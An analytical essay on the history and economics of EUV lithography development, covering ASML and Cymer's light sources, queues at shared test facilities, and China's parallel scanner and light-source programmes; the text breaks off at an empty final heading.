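### ASML's alpha demo tools

ASML began its own prototype in 2001 with what VerWey describes as a small group and modest resources. Intel's consortium had hoped to have a machine in a factory by 2004. ASML shipped its two alpha demo tools in 2006, one to imec and one to a college in Albany, New York. ASML (2006) expected the tools to be essential for developing the masks, resists and other technology that EUV would need.

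The Albany machine cost $65 million and produced its first images within six months of delivery, according to *EUV Tool Produces Images* (2007). Installation at imec took longer, largely because of the light source. ASML had planned to use a xenon discharge but switched to tin to get more light, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Slowly but surely, EUV moves toward reality*. A filter can protect the mirrors from tin debris, but it may also block some of the light, which would require an even stronger source.

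Kemp and Wurm show how closely the work on different parts was linked. With a 115-watt source and a resist that needs 5 millijoules per square centimetre, they allow 9 seconds per wafer for exposure and 27 for overhead, such as moving and aligning the wafer, which gives 100 wafers an hour. If the resist needs twice the dose, exposure takes 18 seconds and output falls to 80. Output returns to 100 if the source power is doubled to 230 watts or the overhead is cut to 18 seconds.

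Separate teams can work on the source, the resist and the stages at the same time. But if the resist falls short, the source team needs twice the power or the stage team has to save nine seconds, and neither may find out until late in its own work. Resist makers had particular trouble because they needed EUV machines to test their materials and had very few until the mid-2000s.

### Tin on the collecting mirror

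ASML aimed to ship its next machine, the NXE:3100, in 2009, according to *Extreme UltraViolet Lithography* (Benschop, Banine and colleagues), but the first one shipped in 2010. By March 2011 it was running at a chipmaker and a second was on its way, according to *EUV lithography at chipmakers has started* (Wagner, Bacelar and colleagues, 2011).

Five of the six machines had Cymer's source, and tin from its plasma damaged the collecting mirror. Fast ions wore away the mirror's coating, and slower atoms settled on the mirror and absorbed light. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) reports that in early 2011 a mirror lost 10% of its reflectivity after 2 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 11 hours of firing.

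Cymer tried two protective coatings on sources at customers' sites. A year later, one coating had survived 28 billion pulses with no loss of reflectivity, and the other 11 billion. The first figure equals six and a half days of continuous firing, far short of Cymer's goal of a year.

Cymer was also adding the pre-pulse, which increased the light output but also made the plasma throw out more ions, with higher energies, so the mirror was harder to protect. At the rate Mizoguchi gives for 2015, when sources were much stronger, a mirror would have lost about 15% of its reflectivity over 28 billion pulses. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but the problem seems to have returned as power rose.

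Replacing parts also took time. Cymer's sources were available about 70% of the time in 2012, and most of the downtime was for scheduled changes of mirrors and droplet generators. A droplet generator held enough tin for only about a week.

### From seven wafers an hour to production

In October 2012, ASML reported that the NXE:3100s had exposed more than 23,000 wafers at up to 7 an hour. It planned to deliver 11 of the next model, the NXE:3300B, in 2013. Its 2014 target of 69 wafers an hour would require 105 watts from the light source.

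According to WikiChip, only three NXE:3300Bs shipped in 2013 and five in 2014. Peeters, Lok and colleagues (2014), in *EUV lithography*, reported good image quality and accurate alignment between layers. The main problem was the light source, which was still too weak and stopped too often. In October 2014 two customers managed 500 wafers in a day, according to Optics.org (2014). A machine running at 69 wafers an hour without a break would have exposed 1,656.

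*Enabling sub-10nm node lithography* (Van de Kerkhof, Jasper and colleagues, 2017) presents the NXE:3400B as the model that brought EUV into high-volume manufacturing. It could expose 125 wafers an hour. Because the source was now strong enough, the stages needed work so that they could move fast enough to keep up. By 2018, ASML had reached 140 wafers an hour in its factory with a 246-watt source.

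### What the 2012 money paid for

ASML received a large sum from its customers partway through this sequence, which makes it a useful case for asking whether money saves time. In July 2012 it invited its largest customers to buy shares and help pay for its research. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to pay €3.85 billion for 23% of the company and to contribute another €1.38 billion to research from 2013 to 2017.

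At most about €830 million of the total was available for EUV, though people sometimes treat the whole amount as EUV funding. ASML passed all the money from the share sale on to its other shareholders, and only the €1.38 billion went to research. Intel contributed €829 million of the research money, including €553 million for machines to handle larger, 450-millimetre wafers, which chipmakers never adopted.

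Even this money was mainly meant to speed up EUV "beyond this current generation", as ASML put it, with results due in the second half of the decade. But Cymer's chief executive, Bob Akins, expected a significant part of it to go into light sources.

ASML's other large expense was Cymer itself, which it agreed to buy in October 2012 for €1.95 billion. ASML said the customers' programme had made the purchase easier. Akins explained the reasons for the deal at a staff meeting, and Cymer filed the transcript with the US securities regulator. A DUV laser can stand on a different floor from the scanner and send its light up through a pipe. In an EUV machine, the vessel that contains the plasma sits inside the scanner, so designing or repairing one affects the other. While they were separate companies, ASML and Cymer could not share all their information, and sometimes both did the same work because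 neither was sure the other would succeed.

The purchase was therefore a way to shorten each round by letting one team work on the source and the scanner together, rather than a way to add a branch. At first it probably had little effect, because competition law prevented the companies from merging their work before the deal closed. ASML (2013) announced the closing on 30 May 2013, more than seven months after the agreement.

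### Did the money bring EUV forward?

The dates give little sign that buying Cymer sped up EUV development. When ASML announced the deal, it was promising 69 wafers an hour for production in 2014, but the first EUV chips reached customers in 2019. The light source reached 55 watts by July 2013, only two months after the merger, so most of that work must have come earlier.

EUV might have taken even longer without the money, though this can't be tested. If ASML spent half of its €6 billion on EUV between 2013 and 2019, and the customers' €830 million came on top of that, the customers increased EUV spending by about 28%. With Graves's elasticities of 1 to 2, the increase would have saved roughly 0.8 to 1.7 years.

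This estimate assumes that ASML would not otherwise have spent the money. VerWey describes the company as strapped for cash in 2012, but it had a regular share buyback programme at the time, which it suspended for regulatory reasons. So it could probably have found another €165 million a year for its most important project. The customers' commitment may have mattered more as a sign that they would buy the machines. Intel, for example, also promised advance orders.

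Cymer was less able to increase its spending. It had spent about $600 million on EUV development and another $100 million on equipment, all from the profits on its other products. In 2012 chipmakers were buying less while EUV costs kept rising, and Akins told staff there was little left for bonuses. If Cymer had stayed independent and business had worsened, it might have had to slow EUV development. The purchase removed that risk as well as the duplicated work, so it probably saved more time than the research contributions did.

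### The most that extra branches can save

The history of these machines suggests a limit on what parallel work can achieve. Suppose a project takes T years with one branch, and that developers have to do a share s of the work in sequence on whole machines. If n branches can divide the rest evenly, the project takes

T × (s + (1 − s)/n) years.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the time approaches sT. The project can therefore go at most 1/s times as fast, even with unlimited branches. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program can run on many processors.

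ASML took 18 years to go from starting its prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If s was 0.6, the sequential work took 10.8 years and the rest took 7.2. Two branches would have cut the total to 14.4 years and ten to 11.5, but no number of branches could have cut it below 10.8.

| Share done in sequence | Two branches | Five branches | Ten branches | Time floor | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
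| 0.3 | 11.7 years | 7.9 years | 6.7 years | 5.4 years | 3.3 times |
| 0.6 | 14.4 years | 12.2 years | 11.5 years | 10.8 years | 1.7 times |
| 0.7 | 15.3 years | 13.7 years | 13.1 years | 12.6 years | 1.4 times |

The value of 0.6 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured s for EUV. The dates give only a wide range. ASML had complete machines in use for the last 13 of the 18 years, or 72%. This probably overestimates s, because much of the progress in those years came from light-source work that engineers could do on test benches. A low estimate comes from ASML's five generations of machines, counting the NXE:3350B. If each needed a year of work that engineers could do only on the complete machine, s would be about 0.28.

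The formula overstates the gain from parallel work, because real branches never divide a task evenly and some produce nothing useful. But it also sets the minimum time too high, because it treats the sequential work as fixed. The Engineering Test Stand team started that work sooner by assembling the machine with temporary parts, and merging with Cymer may have shortened ASML's rounds. A developer with plenty of money can reduce the minimum time in such ways, but not by adding branches.

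### Building several complete machines at once

A developer could also try to reduce s by building many copies of the whole machine. If each copy exposes different faults, engineers can find them at the same time instead of one after another.

ASML was partly equipped to do this. Stoeldraijer (2009) describes a manufacturing area for the NXE:3100 with a crane that could serve four assembly rooms, each with its own megawatt of power. Customers also paid for the copies. Six NXE:3100s at $120 million each would have cost $720 million, about as much as Cymer had spent on EUV by 2012.

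By 2013, all six NXE:3100s were at customers' sites, where makers of memory chips, processors and other logic chips were testing them on different products (Ockwell, Kazinczi and colleagues, 2013, *ASML's NXE platform performance and volume introduction*). Cymer kept four more light sources in its own factory, which let its engineers work on power, lifetime and reliability in parallel. Having several sources in the field also let Cymer test its two mirror coatings at the same time.

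Extra machines help most in finding faults that occur rarely and at random. If a fault appears on average once in 600 days of running, it will take an average of 100 days to appear on one of six machines running at the same time. Extra machines help less when a part wears out slowly. If a mirror takes 100 days to fail, engineers have to wait 100 days however many machines they have, although they can test several remedies at once.

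Extra copies of a machine also can't reveal faults that appear only at higher power than any of them can reach, such as Cymer's overheated lenses. In 2012, every NXE:3100 had a weak source.

Slow machines also give engineers little to learn from. If the six NXE:3100s had each been running for a year to a year and a half by October 2012, their 23,000 wafers come to only 7 to 11 a day per machine. By mid-2019 the later models had exposed 4.5 million wafers, according to ASML, about 3.1 million of them after autumn 2017. Those 3.1 million were about 135 times the NXE:3100s' total, from roughly five times as many machines. Most of the increase came from higher speed and fewer stoppages, which ASML had achieved through successive rounds of work on the source. Doubling the number of NXE:3100s would have added another 23,000 wafers, which a single machine running at 140 an hour could expose in a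 week.

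## Shared pilot lines and test facilities

Few companies that develop photoresists, masks or new light sources can afford an EUV machine just for testing, so most share one. When many branches depend on the same test facility, they have to take turns, and work planned in parallel can end up being done in series.

### What a test needs

VerWey lists four parts of a complete lithography system: the exposure tool, the masks, the photoresist with its processing equipment, and the instruments that measure the result. To test one, a developer needs working versions of the other three. A resist maker, for example, needs EUV light, a mask with fine enough patterns and a microscope that can find defects. To learn whether the process makes working chips, the developer also needs a pilot line, a small chipmaking line where engineers can try new tools and processes on real wafers.

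Inspection can delay a test as much as exposure does. The Belgian research centre imec wants no more than one defect per million contact holes (tiny vertical connections in a chip), according to its *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*. To be 95% sure a process meets this standard, engineers would have to inspect about 3 million holes without finding a defect.

*Next Generation Lithography* (2011) described a serious shortage of test equipment. Staff from Cymer, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and SEMATECH wrote the white paper for the US standards agency NIST. It said that a lack of high-resolution exposure tools largely limited progress on the finest resists. Advanced tools that only tested resists had no market, so the paper said governments and companies would have to build them together. The equipment to inspect masks for the 16-nanometre node did not exist, and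 no single company could afford to develop it. The paper was asking for public money, so its writers had a reason to stress the shortage, but resist makers had also lacked EUV machines in the early 2000s.

### The Berkeley exposure tools

The Berkeley laboratory avoided weak plasma sources by taking EUV light from a synchrotron, the Advanced Light Source, so resist makers could start work years before Cymer had a usable source. The laboratory's Center for X-Ray Optics (CXRO) built exposure tools in 2001, 2004 and 2019, each with a larger numerical aperture. SEMATECH backed the 2004 tool, which helped show that resists could print 20-nanometre lines. After Intel's EUV consortium closed in 2004, SEMATECH also worked on the supply of resists and blank masks, and on how long EUV mirrors last.

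CXRO's *MET5* says the newest tool handles four or five wafers in an eight-hour shift and runs ten shifts a week. That is 40 to 50 wafers a week, fewer than a production machine exposes in half an hour. Each exposure covers 200 by 30 micrometres, which is enough to judge a resist but not to make a chip, and is small enough that engineers can try many doses and focus settings on one wafer. Users book shifts, submit a plan for the experiment and can send their samples by post. Advanced Light Source's *Beamline 12.0.1* says the laboratory's tools test 1,500 new EUV material systems a year, though it lists access as restricted.

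Relying on one synchrotron is risky. The Advanced Light Source shut down in July 2026 for the rest of the year so that engineers could replace its main electrical switch station. According to the facility, an upgrade will close it again for at least two years, starting no earlier than October 2027, and full operation may not return until a year or more after that. CXRO's microscope for inspecting EUV masks uses the same synchrotron, so resist and mask developers lose access to their instruments at the same time. The newest exposure tool can also run on a small discharge source, but the upgrade schedule still includes closing its beamline.

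### imec and the Veldhoven laboratory

Small exposure tools can't show how a resist performs across a whole wafer or in a finished chip. Many companies go to imec to find out. Chipmakers and their suppliers share the cost of its research, and industry provided 75% of its budget in 2024.

ASML's newest EUV machines, known as High-NA, have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. Dividing the 13.5-nanometre wavelength by the aperture gives about 25 nanometres, down from 41. In June 2024 ASML and imec opened a laboratory around the first prototype in Veldhoven, where ASML is based. The laboratory took years to build and integrate, according to ASML (2024).

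Chipmakers could use the facility to develop their own confidential processes before their factories had working High-NA machines. Suppliers could test materials and equipment there, and imec and its research partners worked on later generations of the technology. Some of the processing before and after exposure stayed in imec's cleanroom in Leuven, so those wafers had to travel between Belgium and the Netherlands.

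imec also saved High-NA time by doing some tests on an older machine. A High-NA scanner prints only half the usual area at once, so a large chip may need two exposures that join precisely. imec studied how to join them on a standard EUV scanner.

A newer High-NA machine reached Leuven in March 2026, and imec (2026) expected to fully qualify it by the last quarter of the year. The Veldhoven laboratory was to stay open in the meantime. The machine belongs to NanoIC, the largest of the EU's new pilot lines. According to Tyndall National Institute's *NanoIC Pilot Line*, start-ups and universities can use NanoIC to explore chip designs, chipmakers to evaluate new equipment, and suppliers to test and refine their products.

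Open-access pilot lines aren't necessarily quick to get into. FAMES, another of the EU's pilot lines, takes applications once a year, in spring, and selects among them, according to Evertiq's *FAMES Pilot Line launches open-access call for EU chip industry* (2025). A developer whose prototype is ready at a random time of year would wait six months on average just to apply.

### The American centre in Albany

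The United States planned to spend up to $825 million on a similar national facility at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York. Natcast, the non-profit that ran the national semiconductor centre, opened the EUV Accelerator there in July 2025. Members could immediately propose projects for a standard EUV machine, and Natcast (2025) promised a High-NA machine for 2026.

In late August, less than two months after the opening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was taking back $7.4 billion from Natcast. He argued that the previous administration had broken the law by giving an outside body the authority of a government agency. Zhang (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* that Natcast lost the funding for the EUV Accelerator and two other planned centres, and laid off most of its staff.

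NIST took over the national centre's programme. In June 2026 it finalised a $150 million award to xLight, a start-up building a prototype free-electron laser for EUV lithography, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The government had stopped paying for shared test capacity and was funding one of the development efforts that might need it.

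Albany got its High-NA machine anyway, because New York State and several companies had a separate plan. The centre opened on 30 November 2026, after its first wafer runs, and officials expected to finish qualifying the machine within days (*Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs*, 2026). Its partners include IBM, Micron, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. The main loss was probably the national scheme that would have let other researchers apply for time on the machine.

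### How a queue slows every branch

Waiting times rise steeply as a test facility nears capacity. Suppose a facility has one line and can run 10 test campaigns a year, so a campaign lasts about five weeks on average. Requests arrive at random, campaign lengths vary at random, and the facility handles requests in the order they arrive. If it can run μ campaigns a year (here, 10) and receives λ requests a year, the average time from request to result is 1/(μ − λ) years.

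The average is six months with 8 requests a year, almost five of them spent waiting, and two years with 9.5 requests. The table also shows the results if every campaign takes the same time, or if the facility adds a second identical line.

| Requests a year | One line, varying campaigns | One line, equal campaigns | Two lines, varying campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 months | 1.8 months | 1.3 months |
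| 8 | 6.0 months | 3.6 months | 1.4 months |
| 9 | 12.0 months | 6.6 months | 1.5 months |
| 9.5 | 24.0 months | 12.6 months | 1.5 months |

Suppose a well-funded developer adds branches that together need another 1.5 campaigns a year, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. Tests then take four times as long for everyone, including the developer's original branch. If that branch needs three campaigns, each based on the result of the last, its testing will take six years instead of 18 months. The extra branches could easily delay the project more than they help it.

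Closures have a similar effect. If the facility shuts for six months while requests continue at 8 a year, four campaigns pile up. After it reopens, it has spare capacity for only two extra campaigns a year, so clearing the backlog takes about two years.

The developer could also pay to go first. If 2 of the 9.5 requests a year have priority over all the others, those 2 take an average of 2.6 months, and the average for the rest rises from two years to about two and a half. This works for a single rich developer, but not for an industry in which several developers pay for priority.

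Real facilities don't work quite like this, because they schedule shifts in advance, turn some applicants away, and lose others who find another way to test. None of the facilities described here appears to publish waiting times or how many requests it refuses, so it's unclear which row of the table is closest to reality. Restricted access at Berkeley, annual selection at FAMES and the complaints in the 2011 white paper suggest that exposure time is scarce, but they don't show how many months developers have lost waiting for it.

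### Whether money can remove the queue

In the example, a second line cuts the average from two years to about six weeks, but each line would then be idle more than half the time. A public facility might struggle to justify that idle capacity, while a developer for whom each month is worth millions could consider it a bargain.

Adding a pilot line takes years, however. The times in the next table run from the public announcement, or for the EUV Accelerator from the government's choice of Albany, so they exclude earlier planning.

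| Facility | Cost | Start | Ready for use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's newest exposure tool | Almost $10 million | December 2011 | First user shifts in spring 2019 | More than 7 years |
| NanoIC at imec | €2.5 billion | May 2024 | High-NA machine due to be qualified in late 2026 | About 2.5 years |
| High-NA centre in Albany | Part of a $10 billion initiative | December 2023 | First wafers in November 2026 | Almost 3 years |
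| EUV Accelerator in Albany | Up to $825 million planned | October 2024 | July 2025, with a standard EUV machine | 8 to 9 months |

The Berkeley facility was the cheapest and took the longest. Berkeley Lab (2011) described the project as a way to share test tools that were too expensive for individual manufacturers, and industry agreed to supply the optics and several million dollars. It is unclear how much sooner the project would have finished with more money.

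The EUV Accelerator opened quickly because it used equipment Albany already had. Using existing equipment is a good way to give more people access, but it mostly redistributes machine time instead of adding to it.

NanoIC's budget covers much more than one scanner. The EU is paying €700 million, national and regional governments another €700 million, and ASML and other companies the remaining €1.1 billion, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026). The first new cleanroom covers 2,000 square metres, and imec plans another of 4,000 square metres. The line is due to gain more than a hundred tools across six countries over five years.

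Even after the machine arrives, it needs months of work. The first parts of Albany's scanner had reached New York by July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research*), about four months before the first wafers. imec allowed roughly seven to nine months between arrival and full qualification. Staff can also be hard to find. A former official told Zhang that carrying out Natcast's plans would take 200 to 300 people, many with technical expertise.

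A new test line also needs the same scarce machines it is meant to improve. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports that a High-NA scanner costs about $380 million. While a scanner is on a pilot line, it isn't producing chips for sale. But a pilot line needs only one or two scanners, each of which would be less than 1% of the 110 EUV machines ASML had planned to make in 2028. High-NA machines are presumably harder to spare.

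The shortage therefore depends more on who gets the machines than on how many there are. ASML has good reasons to supply imec, whose research prepares customers to use ASML's products, and in March 2025 it agreed to install its whole product range there. A company developing a rival scanner could not count on ASML to supply it. It might still need ASML's machines, for example to print the other layers of a test chip and check that the layer printed by its own scanner lines up with them.

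Chipmakers have far more test capacity than the shared facilities do. According to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026), High-NA machines had processed more than a million wafers by September 2026, including tests, research and production of Intel's Panther Lake processors. Berkeley's newest tool would need almost 400 years to expose that many. Berkeley tests materials on tiny areas, so the comparison is unfair, but faults that appear only after long use are much easier to find in a factory.

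A well-funded developer can avoid most of the queue by ordering a test line with the first prototypes. If the prototypes need three years of bench work, the line should be ready when they are. Waiting until the prototypes work on the bench before ordering the line could add two and a half to three years. The alternative is to persuade a chipmaker to give up factory time. TSMC did so for immersion lithography, and Chinese toolmakers are now asking Chinese chipmakers to do the same.

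## China's parallel lithography programmes

Chinese chipmakers have a strong reason to lend factory time to unproven domestic machines, because export controls stop them from buying the best foreign ones. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and Dutch rules also block some of its advanced DUV machines. The Chinese government and several companies are therefore paying for domestic versions of both and for several rival EUV light sources.

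Much of this work is secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources or from companies describing their own products, so the table shows what each result is based on.

| Team | Project | Latest reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) | Scanners that print without water | In volume production, November 2026 | Company figures |
| Aishengna, with staff from Yuliangsheng and SMEE | Immersion scanner | About five machines planned for 2026 | Anonymous sources |
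| Government laboratory in Shenzhen | Complete EUV machine | Makes EUV light but no chips | Anonymous sources |
| Changchun Institute of Optics | Optics for EUV | Got the light through the Shenzhen machine's optics, early 2025 | Anonymous source |
| Lin Nan's team | LPP source with a solid-state laser | 3.42% conversion efficiency, March 2025 | Research paper |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | LDP source | About 100 watts, 2025 | Chinese media |
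| Langdao Silex | LPP source | Just over 15 watts, October 2026 | Company figures |
| Tsinghua University | Accelerator source | Test of the principle, 2021 | Research paper |

### Rivals and parts of one machine

Only some of these teams compete with each other. In March 2025, according to Asia Times, Chinese media described an EUV machine that Huawei was testing at a factory in Dongguan. Harbin was responsible for the light source, Changchun for the optics and SMEE for assembly. If that account is right, the three are working on a single machine. Funding all of them is a division of labour rather than a parallel strategy, because the machine fails if any one of them does.

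The light sources compete directly because a scanner needs only one. SMEE and the start-up Yuliangsheng probably also competed to build an immersion scanner, until a state company took in staff from both.

Extra teams help less when they all work on the same part. Suppose an EUV machine needs a working light source and working optics, and each team has an independent 50% chance of success. With one team on each part, the chance of a working machine is 25%. Adding two more light-source teams raises it to 44%, while adding one team to each part raises it to 56%.

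China may have put more teams on light sources than on optics. At least four are working on light sources, while Changchun is the only institute that Asia Times names for the optics. Other optics teams may exist in secret, though. Each optics team also probably costs more than a light-source team, since a single EUV mirror takes months to make.

Chinese companies are also trying to manage without EUV. Huawei is rearranging the circuits inside its chips to shorten the wiring, which gets more performance out of DUV lithography, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Liu's *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (2026) describes a company that uses nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. Experts disagree about whether nanoimprint can produce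 enough good chips and whether it is useful for much besides optical chips.

### Immersion scanners reach the factories

DUV is further along than the other of China's two programmes. In November 2026 SMEE, founded in 2002, exhibited models of two scanners that print without water, at wavelengths of 248 and 365 nanometres. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the company's claim that 90% of key parts are made in China. SMEE also says that its machines run more than 92% of the time and have processed over ten million wafers, according to *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 21世纪经济报道.

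A scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour for 92% of the year processes about 1.6 million wafers, so only six or seven such machines would be needed to process ten million in a year. Ten million wafers is still far more factory experience than any other Chinese lithography machine appears to have.

Immersion scanners matter more, because Chinese chipmakers use them for their most advanced chips. These scanners can print 28-nanometre chips with one exposure per layer, and 7-nanometre chips with several. In August 2023 two state-owned shareholders set up a company called Aishengna with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, or about $1.03 billion (Li, 2026, *China's DUV shock*). Aishengna has begun producing immersion scanners, according to a July Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The story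 relies on one anonymous source, who also said that the company had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

Aishengna planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) compares this with the 130 immersion scanners ASML expected to ship in 2026, and says late deliveries from suppliers had held back Chinese output. ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. If its shipments rise by the same proportion, to 169, Aishengna's planned output would rise from about 4% of ASML's to about 12%.

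Nobody outside the programme knows how good the scanners are. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. On 29 July Reuters expected the first deliveries later in the year, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered five and that tests in chip factories had begun. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that producing a handful of machines is very different from producing machines that can run in mass production, where alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers matter.

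Even with a good scanner, Chinese chipmakers would also need photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type used in immersion scanners, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Chipmakers could keep importing the resist, but foreign governments might restrict those sales too.

Export controls could also make a mediocre domestic scanner much more valuable. In April 2026 a committee of the US Congress approved the MATCH Act, a bill that covers the servicing of foreign machines as well as their sale. If ASML could no longer repair the scanners it has sold to China, Chinese chipmakers would lose more from each month without a replacement. In Scherer's analysis, that larger loss justifies paying for more branches and more overlap.

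China seems to have started with separate immersion teams and then merged them, which resembles Nelson's advice to run parallel projects early, while they are cheap. But it isn't clear that anyone compared the designs before the merger. Aishengna was two years old when SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, began testing Yuliangsheng's scanner in September 2025, and the merger date isn't public.

The start of production surprised some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, which in June 2026 had expected China to make immersion scanners on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because five machines a year is hardly a commercial scale. But it looks much less likely than it did, since 20 machines in 2027 would be a fourfold increase in a year.

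### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes an EUV prototype that a team of former ASML engineers finished in Shenzhen in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said it was making EUV light but hadn't yet produced working chips. The team tried and failed to match the size of ASML's most advanced machines, which are about as big as a school bus, then made its prototype many times larger to get more power. It now fills almost a whole factory floor.

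The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips. Two months later Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The programme's existence is therefore fairly certain, but its dates and the state of the machine are known only from anonymous sources.

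The 2028 target is for a few working chips from a prototype, a much earlier milestone than the first commercial chips made with ASML's EUV machines, which appeared in 2019. A closer comparison might be ASML's alpha demo tools, which shipped in 2006 and had exposed only about 3,000 wafers by 2010. ASML reached commercial production 9 to 13 years later, depending on whether the count starts in 2010 or 2006. If the Shenzhen machine makes its first chips in 2030 and China completes the remaining work in half ASML's time, commercial production would start between about 2034 and 2037.

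Experts disagree about whether China can go even that fast. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports doubts that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that success was only a matter of time. He would consider a powerful, reliable and fairly clean light source meaningful progress.

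### Four rival light sources

Lin Nan worked on light sources at ASML until 2021, then returned to China to join the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. His team there filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Asia Times found no public evidence that he works on the Shenzhen machine.

ASML heats the tin with a carbon dioxide laser, while Lin's team uses a solid-state laser. Chinese companies already make many solid-state lasers for industry, and a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times thought the choice would also avoid patents on the carbon dioxide system. In a paper published in March 2025, the team reported turning 3.42% of the laser's energy into useful EUV light. A Dutch research centre reached 3.2% in a similar experiment in 2019. Lin's team thinks 6% is possible in theory, and gives 5.5% as the commercial standard.

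At 3.42% efficiency, a source needs 1.6 times as much laser power as one at 5.5% to make the same amount of light. That gap isn't hopeless, but efficiency is only part of the problem. The team's laser pulses carried up to 600 millijoules. Firing 600-millijoule pulses 50,000 times a second would take 30 kilowatts of laser power, and about 205 watts of light would reach the scanner if four-fifths were lost on the way. Asia Times compares the experiment's laser to tattoo-removal lasers, so it must have fired far more slowly. The experiment also couldn't show how long a collecting mirror would last in a source running at full power.

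The Harbin team, led by Zhao Yongpeng, is developing LDP, the discharge method that Ushio stopped pursuing for use in scanners in 2013. Chinese media put the Harbin source's output at about 100 watts, compared with nearly 600 for ASML's sources. Ushio's best complete source produced 74 watts in short bursts, so 100 watts in continuous use would be an advance. But the Harbin figure is hard to compare with Ushio's without knowing where the team measured the light and how long the source ran. Some analysts think LDP will be difficult to scale up, as Cymer concluded about discharge sources in 2004.

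Langdao Silex is a start-up linked to a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company's light source produces just over 15 watts and that 90% of its components are made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, identifies power and long-term stability as the main difficulties. Cymer's sources were at a similar stage in 2011, when they gave customers up to 10 watts, and took another seven years to reach a steady 250. Langdao expects to be ready for mass production in three to five years. It may well go faster than Cymer because it knows which design worked, but testing whether the parts that wore out at high power will last still takes a long time.

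Tsinghua researchers have also proposed a source based on a particle accelerator. Electrons would circulate in a ring in extremely short bunches, so that the light waves they emit would add together instead of partly cancelling out. In 2021 researchers from Tsinghua and Germany reported a successful test of the bunching at a ring in Berlin, though it did not produce EUV light. The other three branches all use tin plasma, so the problem of tin debris dirtying the mirrors could delay all of them. An accelerator would use no tin, which makes it the most independent of the four branches.

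Developing four light sources is reasonable if the teams cost little and someone can choose between the results. But it isn't clear who will choose, or whether all four sources would fit the same scanner, as ASML's LPP and DPP sources did. An accelerator ring would also need a different building from a tin source.

### Secrecy and coordination

Huawei keeps its chip teams apart, and few employees know how much work is under way. One of Reuters' sources said the teams don't know what the others are doing. Recruits in Shenzhen received identity cards with false names and had to use those names even with former ASML colleagues they recognised.

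Isolation does less harm to rivals than to teams building parts of one machine. Rival light-source teams that can't see each other's results will repeat some of each other's mistakes, but they may also try more varied designs. Teams working on different parts need up-to-date figures from each other. For example, if Changchun's mirrors reflected only 60% of the light instead of 67%, a machine with ten of them would need a source three times as powerful. A source team that learned this late might have spent years working towards the wrong target.

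Secrecy caused similar trouble in the Manhattan Project, where Groves didn't know how far the Navy had got with thermal diffusion. Once he understood the problem, he could order the uranium plants to work together, but China's DUV programme seems to have had nobody in that position until Huawei took on the role.

*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Huawei is investing in lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into chip factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, compared Huawei's role to project management, saying that a prototype achieves nothing alone because thousands of suppliers and customers have to move together. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) also describes Huawei as a central organiser.

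This suggests that China had been paying for many of the parts without giving anyone enough authority to combine them. More branches would not have fixed that. Huawei can pass information between isolated teams and offer them time on a working chip line, which most toolmakers struggle to get. SMIC and Huawei are testing Yuliangsheng's scanner on their own lines.

The delay caused by the lack of a coordinator is hard to estimate. Asia Times dates the large increase in lithography funding to 2019, seven years before Aishengna began production. TSMC's engineers took immersion from a first machine to mass production in about three years, but they started with an experienced supplier and a working dry scanner. China would have spent some of its extra four years building up suppliers even with a coordinator.

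### Money, corruption and publicity

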